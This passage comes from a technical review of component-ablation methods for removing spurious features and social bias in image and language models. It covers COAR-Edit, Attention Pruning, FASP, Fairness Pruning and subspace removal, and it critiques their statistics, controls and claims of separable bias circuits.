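In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, each random set contains 1,136 of the 22,720 filters. Shah and colleagues used 100,000 sets per image, so each filter was ablated in about 5,000 of them. They then ablated new random sets of the same size, and the predicted margins correlated with the real ones at 0.65 on average. The best of the four alternatives they tried, scoring filters by ablating them one at a time, reached only 0.34. Squaring these correlations suggests that the two methods explain roughly 42% and 12% of the variation.

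COAR used more computation here than one-at-a-time ablation, which takes only 22,720 runs per image to ablate every filter once. But COAR still did better with a fifth as many random sets, or 20,000. It also works on language models. The correlation was 0.85 for GPT-2 on short stories and 0.66 for Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions, with 2.5% of the components ablated.

### Why a linear model can work

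Components interact, so a sum of fixed effects can't be exactly right. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the linear model on the grounds that it predicts well. It does so partly because the regression uses random sets of ablations, which makes a component's score roughly its average effect over many different states of the other components. Ablating a component alone measures its effect only when all the others are intact.

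Suppose filters A and B both detect feathers, and either one is enough to add 2 to the margin. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so one-at-a-time ablation gives both a score of zero. B is ablated in 5% of COAR's random sets, and ablating A lowers the margin by 2 only in those sets. The same holds with A and B swapped, so each gets a score of about 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

That is better than zero but still far too low. The regression predicts that ablating both filters will lower the margin by 0.2, when it will actually fall by 2. Random test sets would rarely expose the error, because only about one in 400 contains both filters. People making a repair deliberately pick components that behave alike, so they are more likely to ablate both. The correlation of 0.65 therefore doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for the sets they choose, and each repair needs its own test.

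Self-repair causes the same problem in language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared each head's effect before and after ablating the main heads. This comparison identified backup heads better than scores from the intact model did (0.941 against 0.665, where 0.5 is chance).

Smaller changes to the procedure have less effect. In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, the correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when the test sets contained 15% of the filters instead of 10%. Halving the filters' activations instead of zeroing them gave similar scores.

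### From scores to a repair

COAR scores a component separately for each image. To repair a model, Shah and colleagues combine these scores in a procedure called COAR-Edit. It needs a few target images, on which the model should improve, and a few reference images, on which it should stay the same. The ranking score is a *t*-statistic:

*τ* = (mean of *w* on targets − mean of *w* on references) / √(*σ*²ₜ/*n*ₜ + *σ*²ᵣ/*n*ᵣ)

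Here *σ*² is the variance of the component's scores within each set of images and *n* is the number of images. COAR-Edit ablates the *k* components with the lowest *τ*.

The statistic *τ* measures only the difference between a filter's scores on the target images and on the reference images. A filter whose scores average −0.4 on ten targets and 0 on ten references, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both, has a *τ* of about −3. Ablating it should help the targets and not affect the references. A filter that averages 0.1 on the targets and 0.5 on the references, with the same standard deviations, has the same *τ*, but ablating it should hurt both.

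A low *τ* also doesn't show that a filter responds to the background. Suppose one filter favours whichever bird matches the background and another favours "landbird" on every image. Their effects on the margin, in arbitrary units, are:

| | Waterbird on land (target) | Waterbird on water | Landbird on land | Landbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background filter | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| "Landbird" filter | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

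If the references contain equal numbers of examples from the other three groups, both filters average +1/3 on them with the same variance, so they get the same *τ*. Ablating the "landbird" filter would push the model toward "waterbird" without making it less dependent on the background. Shah and colleagues' method of choosing *k* offers some protection, because they tracked worst-group accuracy on a validation set, and too large a push would lower accuracy on landbirds.

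### What the repairs achieved

They tried COAR-Edit on four kinds of spurious feature:

| Spurious feature | Components ablated | Accuracy where the feature misleads | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background (Waterbirds, ResNet-50) | 210 of 22,720 filters | 64% → 83% (worst group) | No drop in average accuracy |
| Gender (CelebA, ResNet-50) | 26 of 22,720 filters | 47% → 85% (worst group) | Test accuracy down 5 points |
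| Planted blue square (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | 25 filters, about 1% | 37% → 84% | At most 1 point on images without the square |
| Text placed on an image (CLIP ViT-B) | 300 of 82,944 weight rows | 51% → 89% | No drop on images without text |

The planted square is the cleanest test because the experimenters added the feature themselves. They put a blue square on half of the airplane pictures in the training data, and the trained model tended to label anything with the square as an airplane. Ablating 25 filters nearly restored the 89% accuracy that the model had on images without the square. The correlation between the margins for the same picture with and without the square rose from 0.41 to 0.92.

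The CLIP repair gives the best evidence that the chosen components weren't specific to the images used for ranking. CLIP often labels an object by a word written on it, such as "taxi". Shah and colleagues computed the scores using images with digitally added text, but the repair also worked on photographs with real text, where accuracy rose from 54% to 86%.

The paper describes the improvement on Waterbirds as comparable to that of specialized training methods, but Group DRO's 91.4% is 8 points higher. Average accuracy stayed stable, which is some evidence that the repair did more than make the model favor "waterbird" for every image, since that would normally lower accuracy on landbirds. However, the paper reports no control with randomly chosen filters.

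CelebA had the largest gain, but also the clearest losses in other groups. The average over its four groups rose from 84% to 90%, which is a total gain of 24 points across the groups. The worst group alone gained at least 38 points, so the other three must have lost about 14 between them.

The ranking needs few labelled images. For Waterbirds, the paper's appendix lists 10 waterbirds on land as targets and 10 images from other groups as references. For CelebA, it lists 20 blond men and 20 others. The main text instead gives 20 images per group. The planted square took ten pairs of images, and the text repair took either 15 or 25 pairs, because the paper is inconsistent. Choosing *k* by worst-group accuracy also requires a group label for every validation image, so the total number of labels is larger than these counts.

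COAR-Edit can make much narrower changes too. Ablating three filters corrected the model's prediction on an ImageNet photograph of a ballpoint pen, which it had labelled "keyboard". Correcting each of the model's validation errors separately in this way lowered overall accuracy by a median of at most 0.2%. This small loss was concentrated on similar images. In the pen example, margins fell most for pictures of pen-like objects. In another edit, ablating eight filters lowered accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left the other classes largely unaffected.

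### Searching over sets of attention heads

COAR still gives each component a single score. *Attention Pruning* (Dasu, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) works on language models and searches directly for a good set of heads instead of ranking them. Its main comparison is with FASP (fairness-aware structured pruning), which ablates heads one at a time, protects those that matter most for predicting text, and prunes the remaining heads that contribute most to bias.

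Both methods use prompts from HolisticBias, a dataset of sentences mentioning people from different social groups. A classifier rates the toxicity of the model's continuations, and the bias score is the sum of the distances between each group's average toxicity and the mean over groups. Perplexity measures the model's ability and is lower when the model predicts ordinary text better. The search needs both measures because meaningless text has little bias. In one small model, GPT-Neo-125M, pruning random heads gave the lowest bias of any method but a perplexity of 54 million.

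Dasu and colleagues use simulated annealing, which starts from a random set of heads and adds or removes one head at a time. The cost of a set is

cost = *ε* × bias + (1 − *ε*) × perplexity

with both quantities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If a change lowers the cost, the algorithm keeps it. If a change raises the cost by Δ, the algorithm keeps it with probability *e*^(−Δ/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature" that falls during the search. For an increase of 0.02, this probability is 67% when *T* is 0.05 but only 2% when *T* is 0.005. Accepting some bad changes early on lets the search leave sets that no single change can improve.

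Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads. Measuring its bias and perplexity with one set of heads pruned takes about 13 minutes on a GPU, so a direct search would cover about five sets an hour. Dasu and colleagues instead measured the effects of pruning about 27,000 random sets, using only a fraction of the bias prompts for each, and trained two small neural networks to predict bias and perplexity from the list of pruned heads. These surrogates can evaluate about 2,900 sets a second. After three hours of searching, the researchers pruned the best set from the real model and measured its bias and perplexity directly.

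| Bias / perplexity | Intact | Attention Pruning | FASP | Best random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428 / 65.3 | 0.288 / 74.9 | 0.310 / 78.2 | 0.333 / 100.7 |
| GPT-2 | 0.402 / 43.6 | 0.255 / 52.1 | 0.270 / 58.1 | 0.292 / 56.3 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.399 / 35.6 | 0.241 / 41.9 | 0.221 / 47.2 | 0.168 / 54 million |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.435 / 17.4 | 0.285 / 18.5 | 0.339 / 19.4 | 0.406 / 17.4 |
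| GPT-J-6B | 0.446 / 11.7 | 0.264 / 13.17 | 0.288 / 13.23 | 0.379 / 14.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.400 / 6.8 | 0.316 / 7.2 | 0.342 / 6.8 | 0.377 / 9.5 |

Attention Pruning beat FASP on both measures in four of the six models. It reduced bias most in GPT-J-6B, by 41%. In Llama-2-7B it reduced bias by 21%, with somewhat higher perplexity than FASP. Pruning the heads with the smallest weights did much worse than either method, and in Llama-2-7B it raised the bias to 0.474.

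The advantage over FASP is fairly small. In GPT-2, the two bias scores differ by 0.015, which is less than the standard deviation across repeated runs of either method. The clearest improvement is in GPT-Neo-1.3B, where the difference is 0.054. Accounting for interactions between heads therefore seems to help, but scoring heads one at a time gives most of the benefit.

The choice of heads matters much more in the three largest models than in GPT-2. In GPT-2, the best random set of heads achieved three quarters of Attention Pruning's reduction in bias, at a slightly higher perplexity. In the three largest models, the best random set achieved between a fifth and two fifths of Attention Pruning's reduction.

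Dasu and colleagues also checked whether reducing gender bias made other biases worse. They measured race, nationality, sexual orientation and age in all six models, and bias fell in all 24 cases. In Llama-2-7B:

| Bias score | Intact | After pruning for gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.458 | 0.385 |
| Nationality | 0.252 | 0.217 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.612 | 0.490 |
| Age | 0.057 | 0.033 |

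One explanation is that the same heads contribute to several biases. Another is that the pruned models are less toxic overall. If the average toxicity for two groups falls from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.1 and 0.2, the bias score halves, though one group's average is still twice the other's. The paper doesn't report average toxicity, so its results fit either explanation. It is also unclear whether the pruned models would still be less biased by a different measure.

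### Compute cost and overfitting

Both methods need a lot of computation. With 100,000 random sets per image, scoring the 20 Waterbirds images takes 2 million forward passes, about as many as 417 epochs of training, though without the backward passes. Shah and colleagues found that using between a half and a fifth as many sets works almost as well.

Attention Pruning takes far more compute. Collecting the data for Llama-2-7B and training the surrogates took about 1,900 GPU hours. Trying a different balance between bias and perplexity then requires only another search, which runs on an ordinary desktop computer. Targeting a different bias would require new measurements, whereas COAR-Edit would need only scores for the new images.

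The two methods can also overfit in different ways. COAR-Edit compares thousands of components on very few images. With ten target and ten reference images, about a hundred of the 22,720 filters would have a *τ* of −3 or lower by chance, even if no filter truly differed between the two groups. Some of the 210 filters ablated on Waterbirds may therefore have been selected by chance. But the procedure tunes only one number, *k*, on the validation set, which limits how closely the repair can fit that set.

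Attention Pruning learns from many more measurements but also chooses among far more sets. Its search can consider about 30 million in three hours, and the set with the best prediction is likely to be worse than the surrogates predict. For Llama-2-7B, the typical error in predicted bias is about 0.07 (the square root of a mean squared error of 0.0046), nearly as large as the 0.084 by which the whole repair lowered bias. Some of this error is measurement noise, since each measurement used a sample of prompts.

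One result suggests that the search exploits prediction errors. When Dasu and colleagues minimized predicted bias alone, the set the search found for Llama-2-7B had a measured bias of 0.37. Minimizing bias and perplexity together gave a lower measured bias of 0.317. They suspect that bias and perplexity have a complex relationship, but a search that selects for prediction errors could produce the same result.

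Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORGE*, reduce the same kind of bias without choosing a set of components to prune. They look for the point where a continuation turns toxic, change the weights to make the responsible token less likely there, and generate the continuation again. If the new continuation is more toxic, they undo the change. They therefore test every edit on the real model, but only on the prompt that led to it.

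### Modelling the interactions

In *High-order component attribution via Kolmogorov–Arnold networks* (2025), Mammeri and Gagné replace COAR's linear regression with a small network that learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. They can use this network to compute how strongly components interact. The abstract reports better predictions of unseen ablations in image classifiers, though the results are preliminary.

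In *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of network to study models that classify particle jets. The network explained about 99% of the variation in one eight-block model's output and about 85% in another's. They perturbed the input particles rather than ablating components, so their results don't show whether the network would produce a better ranking for ablation.

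Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *ProxySPEX*. They zeroed random sets of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded its accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. They then modeled these results with and without interactions between heads, using a linear model for the latter, and used each model to choose which heads to prune. In early, middle and late layers, Llama was more accurate after pruning based on the interaction model than after pruning based on the linear one. The interaction model's choices also beat the best of 5,000 random sets. The aim was to preserve accuracy, not to remove a spurious feature, but both tasks depend on predicting the effect of removing several heads together.

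Butler and colleagues also found that interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, account for much more of the effect in the deeper layers. If vision transformers behave similarly, adding up separate scores will be least reliable in the late layers, where the CLIP studies look for heads to ablate.

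## Ranking by response to a protected attribute: gender and race in language models

COAR and Attention Pruning need thousands of trial ablations to choose components. Ranking a language model's components by their response to a protected attribute takes much less computation, because changing the attribute often means changing one word. The experimenter writes two prompts that are identical except for a name or a group word (such as "man" or "woman"), runs the model on both, and scores each component by how much its behavior differs between them. The components with the highest scores are the candidates for ablation.

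If two prompts differ by only one word, any difference between the model's answers must have passed through components that behaved differently. But a component can also react to the word without affecting the answer, or make a stereotyped answer less likely. A score that measures only the size of the reaction doesn't distinguish these components from the ones that contribute to the bias.

### From paired prompts to pruned heads

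In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used such pairs to study gender bias in GPT-2. In their worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. To test a neuron, they kept the nurse prompt but gave the neuron the value it has on the "man" prompt, then measured how much the ratio changed. They tested attention heads in a similar way, using longer sentences in which "she" becomes "he". The measured change is called the indirect effect, and its sign shows the direction of a component's influence.

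In GPT-2 small, swapping 10 of the 144 attention heads changed the output as much as swapping all of them, and swapping about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of swapping every neuron. Many of the remaining components reduced the effect. The neurons also interacted strongly, since their effects added up to 4.0 when measured one at a time, but swapping them all together gave an effect of 112.3.

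In *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (FASP), Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023) used a signed score to choose which attention heads to prune. A head's score is the model's bias with the head minus its bias without it, so pruning a head with a positive score should reduce bias. In five of the six models, they protected 30% of the heads from pruning. Gender bias fell by between 8% (in Llama 2) and 39.5% (in one of the GPT-Neo models). Dasu and colleagues later compared FASP with Attention Pruning.

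They also checked whether the same heads matter for different biases. In three small models, the head scores for gender, race, nationality and sexual orientation correlated positively, and pruning for gender bias also reduced the other three. Religion was the exception. In DistilGPT-2, its head scores correlated negatively with those for gender, and pruning for gender bias slightly increased religion bias. A general drop in toxicity could explain the shared improvement, as with Attention Pruning.

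### Names and prices in Llama-3-8B

Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, tested directly whether components chosen in one setting reduce bias in another. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for advice about a named person. In the main scenario, the user wants to buy something from that person and asks for an initial offer in dollars. The 64 names are ones that Americans strongly associate with Black or white people, and each group has a single surname (Washington or Becker). The researchers ran every prompt 100 times and computed the standardized mean difference:

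SMD = (mean offer for Black-associated names − mean offer for white-associated names) / pooled standard deviation

Ma and colleagues tried 30 products and kept the ten with the largest gaps, including a chair, a car and a piano. The average SMD over these ten was −0.59. If the offers for a product had a standard deviation of $100, this SMD would mean that the model suggested offering sellers with Black-associated names $59 less on average.

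They scored neurons and attention heads differently. A neuron's score is its activation times its weight, added up over the tokens of the prompt. A head's score is the largest attention weight that any later token gives to any token of the name. Averaging over the names in each group gives two rankings, one for Black-associated names and one for white-associated names. The components to prune are a set difference:

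pruned = (top of the Black-name ranking) minus (top of the white-name ranking)

After a search over cut-offs, they used the top 40% and top 35% of neurons, and the top 40 and top 5 heads.

Because the cut-offs are unequal, the rule would select components even if the two rankings were identical and no component treated the groups differently. It would select the neurons ranked between 35% and 40%, which is 5% of all neurons, and the heads ranked 6th to 40th. These are the minimum sizes for any pair of rankings, so the rule always prunes at least 35 of the 40 heads that attend most to Black-associated names. Most of those heads probably attend to white-associated names too. The rule also never selects a neuron in the top 1% for both groups, even if it responds far more strongly to one of them.

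Ma and colleagues then pruned sets chosen from increasingly distant prompts and measured the gap on the ten products:

| Prompts used to choose the components | SMD, neurons pruned | SMD, heads pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing pruned | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same product | 0.07 | −0.17 |
| The other nine products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

For the last two rows, Ma and colleagues pruned only the components that the rule had selected for all nine other prompts. Pruning neurons chosen for the same product removed the gap and slightly reversed it. Pruning neurons chosen from other products removed about two thirds of the gap, and pruning those chosen from other contexts removed a little over a third. Pruning heads worked less well in every case, and barely reduced the gap when the heads were chosen from other contexts. Ma and colleagues conclude that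 the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept but also in a highly context-specific way.

### What the price experiment can show

The paper acknowledges that the first row of pruning results is a best case, because it used the same prompt to choose the neurons and to test them. Pruning reduces the gap less in the other rows, but those rows differ in more than context. A neuron has to pass nine selections to enter the shared sets, so these are smaller than the set for a single product, and the cross-context set altered the fewest components. Pruning fewer neurons would probably reduce the gap less even if context made no difference. A comparison with purchase sets trimmed to the same size would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one, or a control with random neurons.

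The overlap between sets is also hard to interpret. Only 12% to 16% of the neurons selected for a prompt in another context were also selected for a given product. Random sets would overlap by at least 5%, since each contains at least that share of all neurons. The neuron score covers the whole prompt rather than just the name, so a different request changes which neurons fall near the cut-offs. The low overlap may therefore reflect different wording more than different mechanisms for race. The services prompts, which ask for a dollar amount as the purchase prompts do, overlapped most with them. The activities prompts ask for hours and the finance prompts ask for a percentage.

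The part that did transfer may partly reflect the surnames used. A neuron that responds to the word "Washington" would tend to be selected in every context and so end up in the shared sets. Pruning such neurons might reduce the price gap for these particular names without reducing it much for other Black-associated names.

To check that pruning didn't break the model, Ma and colleagues measured the share of answers that contain a number within the range of the intact model's answers. It stayed at 0.98 or higher throughout, so refusals, gibberish and extreme prices were rare. The measure doesn't test whether the model still writes, reasons or answers other questions as well as before. It also doesn't test whether the prices are good, because a model that picked a random price from the range would score 1.0. According to the appendix, the range spans all prompt variations, so a price suitable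 for a car might count as plausible for a chair.

A model that gave more erratic prices would also look less biased, because the SMD divides by the standard deviation. With a gap of $59, raising the standard deviation from $100 to $300 would move the SMD from −0.59 to −0.20, although sellers with Black-associated names would still get offers $59 lower. As a partial check, the paper repeats the analysis with the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of prices has to move to match the other, and finds the same trends.

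### An unsigned score

In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) made far smaller changes. They wrote 70 English and 100 Spanish prompt pairs covering age, gender, physical appearance, race and religion. In one pair, the prompts begin "The Christian was applying for the job" and "The Muslim was applying for the job". Both prompts in a pair must have the same number of tokens so that their activations can be compared position by position.

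They studied the MLP neurons of three models with up to 3 billion parameters. In these models a neuron multiplies two numbers, a gate and a content value, and the product is what it passes on. The ranking score is

BiasScore of neuron *i* = average over pairs *p* of | *aᵢ*(first prompt of *p*) − *aᵢ*(second prompt of *p*) |

where *aᵢ* is the neuron's average activity over the tokens of a prompt. They zeroed between 1 and 40 of the neurons with the highest scores for a category.

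To measure the effect they used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Ambiguous questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right choice is to say so. Disambiguated questions do contain the answer. In both cases a positive bias score means that the model leans toward the stereotype and a negative one that it leans the other way. For the religion questions in English:

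| Religion bias score (%) | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous | Disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

In the smaller model, zeroing five neurons lowered bias on ambiguous questions and raised it on disambiguated ones, while zeroing 40 raised both. In the larger model, zeroing five neurons made bias slightly worse, and zeroing 20 nearly eliminated it on ambiguous questions and reversed it on disambiguated ones. Salamandra-2B, a model with much Spanish in its training data, was just as erratic. Its bias score on disambiguated religion questions in Spanish started at about −6.9%, already leaning against the stereotype. Zeroing five religion neurons moved the score to −11.6%, and zeroing 40 moved it to −0.5%.

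Zeroing the same five race neurons in Llama-3.2-1B also had mixed effects on generated text. A police officer approaching a Black man threatened to shoot him before the ablation, but wanted to search him after it. The neighbours of a Latino family were only wrong about the family's nationality before the ablation, but "started to hate them" after it.

Martra and colleagues attribute this to the absolute value in the formula, which keeps the size of a neuron's response to the attribute but discards its direction. The top-ranked neurons therefore include some that strengthen the stereotype and some that weaken it, and the net effect of zeroing them depends on which kind dominates.

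Some of the changes in score may be noise. The ambiguous scores in the table are all multiples of 1/600, so the test probably has 600 such questions. The drop from 5.33% to 3.67% could then come from as few as five answers switching from the stereotype to its opposite. The changes in the 3-billion-parameter model are harder to dismiss as noise, but the paper didn't test randomly chosen neurons. Zeroing any 20 neurons in the last layers might change the score by a similar amount.

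### Two neurons with opposite effects

In this invented example, bias means how much more the model favours a hostile continuation when the prompt says "Muslim" than when it says "Christian". Two neurons react to the change of word:

| | Extra activity for "Muslim" | Contribution to bias |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Neuron B | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Rest of the model | | +0.7 |

The intact model's bias is 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.7 = 0.5. BiasScore ranks neuron B first because it reacts more. Zeroing B alone removes its negative contribution, so the bias triples to 1.5. Zeroing both neurons brings the bias to 0.7, which is still worse than in the intact model. Zeroing more neurons thus raises the bias and then lowers it, much as it did for religion in the 3-billion-parameter model.

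Dropping the absolute value wouldn't solve the problem, because both neurons are more active for "Muslim" and would both get a positive score. They differ in their effect on the output, which can't be determined from activity alone. Martra and colleagues propose computing a signed score from pairs in which the experimenter knows in advance which prompt produces the biased answer. But a neuron that suppresses the stereotype may be most active when the stereotype applies, as B is here. To be useful, the sign has to come from the neuron's effect on the output, as it does for Vig and colleagues and for Zayed and colleagues.

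Even a correct sign isn't enough to determine when to stop ablating. Zeroing only neuron A would leave the bias at −0.3, smaller in magnitude than before but in the opposite direction.

Signed scores have had mixed success. Martra and colleagues contrast their results with those of Voria and colleagues, who used a signed method to find one to three neurons per stereotype in BERT, an older language model. Zeroing those neurons consistently made the stereotyped completion less likely. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) zeroed the neurons with the highest positive Shapley values in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, but bias fell only minimally. A Shapley value is a signed measure of a neuron's contribution to a result, which here seems to have been a classifier's ability to detect stereotypes from the model's activations. If so, a neuron with a positive value helps the classifier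 recognise a stereotype but doesn't necessarily make the model produce one.

### What 99.49% retention means

The abstract of *Fairness Pruning* reports that zeroing at most 40 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B kept 99.49% of the model's general capabilities. That figure is the average over five benchmarks and four sets of neurons, with individual values between 97.93% and 101.34%. Each of these sets contained either 5 or 20 neurons, and the paper gives no capability results for the set of 40.

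The 20 zeroed neurons are about 0.015% of the model's 131,072 MLP neurons. Zeroing almost any set that small would probably leave general benchmarks unchanged, as Martra and colleagues partly acknowledge when they note how robust transformers are to losing neurons. High retention therefore shows that this intervention is safe for these tasks, but it is weak evidence for their stronger claim that bias and general ability run on separable circuits. That claim also requires the zeroed neurons to account for most of the bias, and zeroing them didn't reliably reduce it.

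Retention percentages can also understate losses when a model scores only a little above chance. The lowest retention, 97.93%, was on ARC-Challenge, a science test on which the intact model scored 37.2% and guessing gives about 25%. The drop of 0.77 points is about 6% of the model's margin over guessing.

### Reactions to a prompt and bias in the answer

Removing a neuron that reacts strongly to a protected attribute can have little effect on a model's output. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the top neuron's BiasScore for religion was 32% above the runner-up's, but zeroing it changed the overall bias scores by about 0.1 points and left five of nine test continuations unchanged. Martra and colleagues infer that the rest of the circuit compensates. A simpler explanation is that the neuron reacts strongly to religious words but has little influence on these answers. BiasScore can't distinguish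 between these explanations because it doesn't include the weights that carry a neuron's activity to later layers.

An internal difference can also matter only in some tasks. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, asked three models professional questions and appended lines such as "For reference, I'm a woman". They measured how far the models' activations pointed along an "expertise" direction, which they had computed from sentences by self-described experts and novices. Race and gender changed this score but had little effect on the reading level of the answers. In a hiring task, however, pushing Gemma-2-2B's activations along the same direction raised the share of applicants the model would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 24.8%. Testing only the answers to professional questions would therefore have missed a difference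 that could affect hiring.

The sharpest criticism of these rankings comes from *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026), which audits a method called DiffHeads. DiffHeads scores attention heads on the model's own fair and unfair answers, then takes a set difference much like the one in the price experiment. Alam rebuilt it for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines or hedges.

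Ablating any set of ten heads chosen this way did not make the models fairer. In Qwen, ablation raised the rate of unfair answers from 0.762 to 0.775 or 0.873, depending on how Alam resolved an ambiguity in the original method. In Llama, one version of the method raised the rate from 0.708 to 0.795. The other lowered it to 0.582, but 31% of the responses were too garbled to classify, so Alam excluded that result. Ablating heads chosen by the opposite rule reliably made both models stop declining to answer, so the experiment could detect an effect.

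Alam also compared the chosen heads with ten random sets from the same layers. In Qwen, the random sets gave unfairness rates from 0.641 to 1.000, so a single random set would have been a poor control, as in Kadir and Sonntag's steering test. The audit used only 60 questions to find the heads, against 2,516 in the original work, and it ran compressed versions of the models, so it doesn't prove that DiffHeads never works. It does show the need for random controls, which the studies of prices and religion questions lack.

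Alam found that the choice among four prompt styles explained 64% of the variance in the head score, while whether the answer was unfair explained 27%. Paired prompts avoid part of this problem by holding the wording fixed. But Alam also points out that if only the group word varies, a component that detects the word looks the same as one that carries the bias.

### Separable circuits or context-specific bias

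Martra and colleagues hold that each kind of bias has its own circuit, largely separate from the others and from general ability. Ma and colleagues hold that much of racial bias is specific to the context, so no small set of components drives it everywhere. Both claims could be true, since a circuit could be separate from general ability and still matter only in some contexts. But if each bias has its own circuit, one ranking per protected attribute might be enough for a repair, whereas context-specific bias would require a new ranking for each use of the model.

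The overlap data in *Fairness Pruning* don't fit very well with its claim that at least two thirds of each category's neurons are unique to that category. The paper bases this claim on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons two sets share by the number in at least one of them. In the Llama models, the index for the top 1% of neurons in two categories was between 0.20 and 0.32. For sets of equal size, that means two categories share between a third and a half of their neurons, while random sets would share about 1%. For the same category in English and Spanish, the index was 0.13 to 0.20, so the two languages share only about a quarter to a third. The top neurons for religion in English therefore overlap less with those for religion in Spanish than with those for other categories in English. Some of this difference is probably due to the prompts, because the categories use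 similar sentences within a language.

The location of the neurons may also be partly an artifact. The average score was highest in the last layer in all 30 combinations of model, language and category, but BiasScore compares raw activity across layers, and activations tend to grow with depth. Alam standardized head scores within each layer because otherwise this kind of difference would cause heads to be ranked mostly by their layer.

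Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, provide evidence for both readings. They ranked the connections between components in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama 2 by how much the output changed when a connection carried its value from an altered prompt. The top connections for nationality bias and gender bias barely overlapped, which supports separate circuits. For nationality, though, adding "As expected," to the start of "Afghan people are so" was enough to produce a mostly different set. Gender was more stable: the connections overlapped substantially between a sentence about a doctor's mistake and one about a doctor's miracle. (Their score is also unsigned. Altering the top connections reduced bias in 11 of 12 tests, but raised it by 9% in the other.)

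*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) finds a similar contrast. Ablating features linked to gendered names had much the same effect on every profession, but the effect of ablating features linked to racial names varied widely by profession, with the largest reductions in bias for technical jobs. So the disagreement between the two readings may depend partly on the attribute. A single ranking seems more likely to work for gender than for race or nationality.

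Bias is only partly specific to context. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports moderate to strong correlations between the biases of pre-trained models and those of the same models after prompting, across several attributes and two kinds of task. This suggests a common source that persists when the prompt changes, though it doesn't show that the source is a small set of components. The price experiment also suggests a common source, since ablating neurons from other contexts still removed over a third of the gap.

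Ma and colleagues argue from their results that if bias depends on context, the law should place responsibility on the companies that deploy a model for a particular use, because the developer can't anticipate every use. They see support for this in the European Union's AI Act, which gives deployers of high-risk systems duties of their own. The experiment shows that neurons chosen elsewhere are a poor substitute for neurons chosen on the task itself, but it doesn't rule out a better approach by the developer. Ma and colleagues pruned only the neurons selected in all nine outside prompts, whereas a developer could collect prompts from many uses and prune every neuron selected in any of them. Doing this for a few dozen uses might remove a large part of the model, because each set contains at least 5% of the model's neurons and the sets overlap little.

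## Ablating part of a component: subspaces and sparse autoencoder latents

Pruning a head or neuron removes everything it does, including functions unrelated to the spurious feature. If the feature takes up only part of the component's output, an experimenter can remove that part and keep the rest.

### Several functions in one component

A head's output is a vector, with 64 coordinates in GPT-2, so it can carry more than one kind of information. Language models seem to represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) describes this idea, the superposition hypothesis, as a reason single neurons are hard to interpret. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Sparse Feature Circuits* from a model that reads biographies. One neuron responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences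 and to capital letters and numbers, and they couldn't tell whether it had more to do with gender or with profession.

Suppose a unit vector *v* points in the direction that carries the spurious feature. Subtracting the part of the output *x* that lies along *v* gives

*x′* = *x* − (*x* · *v*) *v*

To remove several perpendicular directions at once, stack them as the rows of a matrix *V* and use *x′* = *x* − *V*ᵀ*Vx*.

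Suppose an invented head has only two output coordinates. In two otherwise identical sentences, it outputs (5, 0) at the word "he" and (1.4, −4.8) at the word "she". The difference between the outputs is (3.6, 4.8), and dividing it by its length, 6, gives the gender direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8).

| | Output | Amount along *v* | After removing *v* | After zeroing the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he" | (5, 0) | 3 | (3.2, −2.4) | (0, 0) |
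| "she" | (1.4, −4.8) | −3 | (3.2, −2.4) | (0, 0) |

Removing *v* makes the two outputs identical, so the head no longer distinguishes the words. It still passes on a vector of length 4, which zeroing the head would have removed. How much this helps depends on the angles between *v* and the directions that later components read. A component that reads the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) gets 4 for both words, before and after the removal. One that reads the first coordinate used to get 5 for one word and 1.4 for the other, and now gets 3.2 for both, so removing gender changes its input too.

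### Removing a gender subspace from 20 heads

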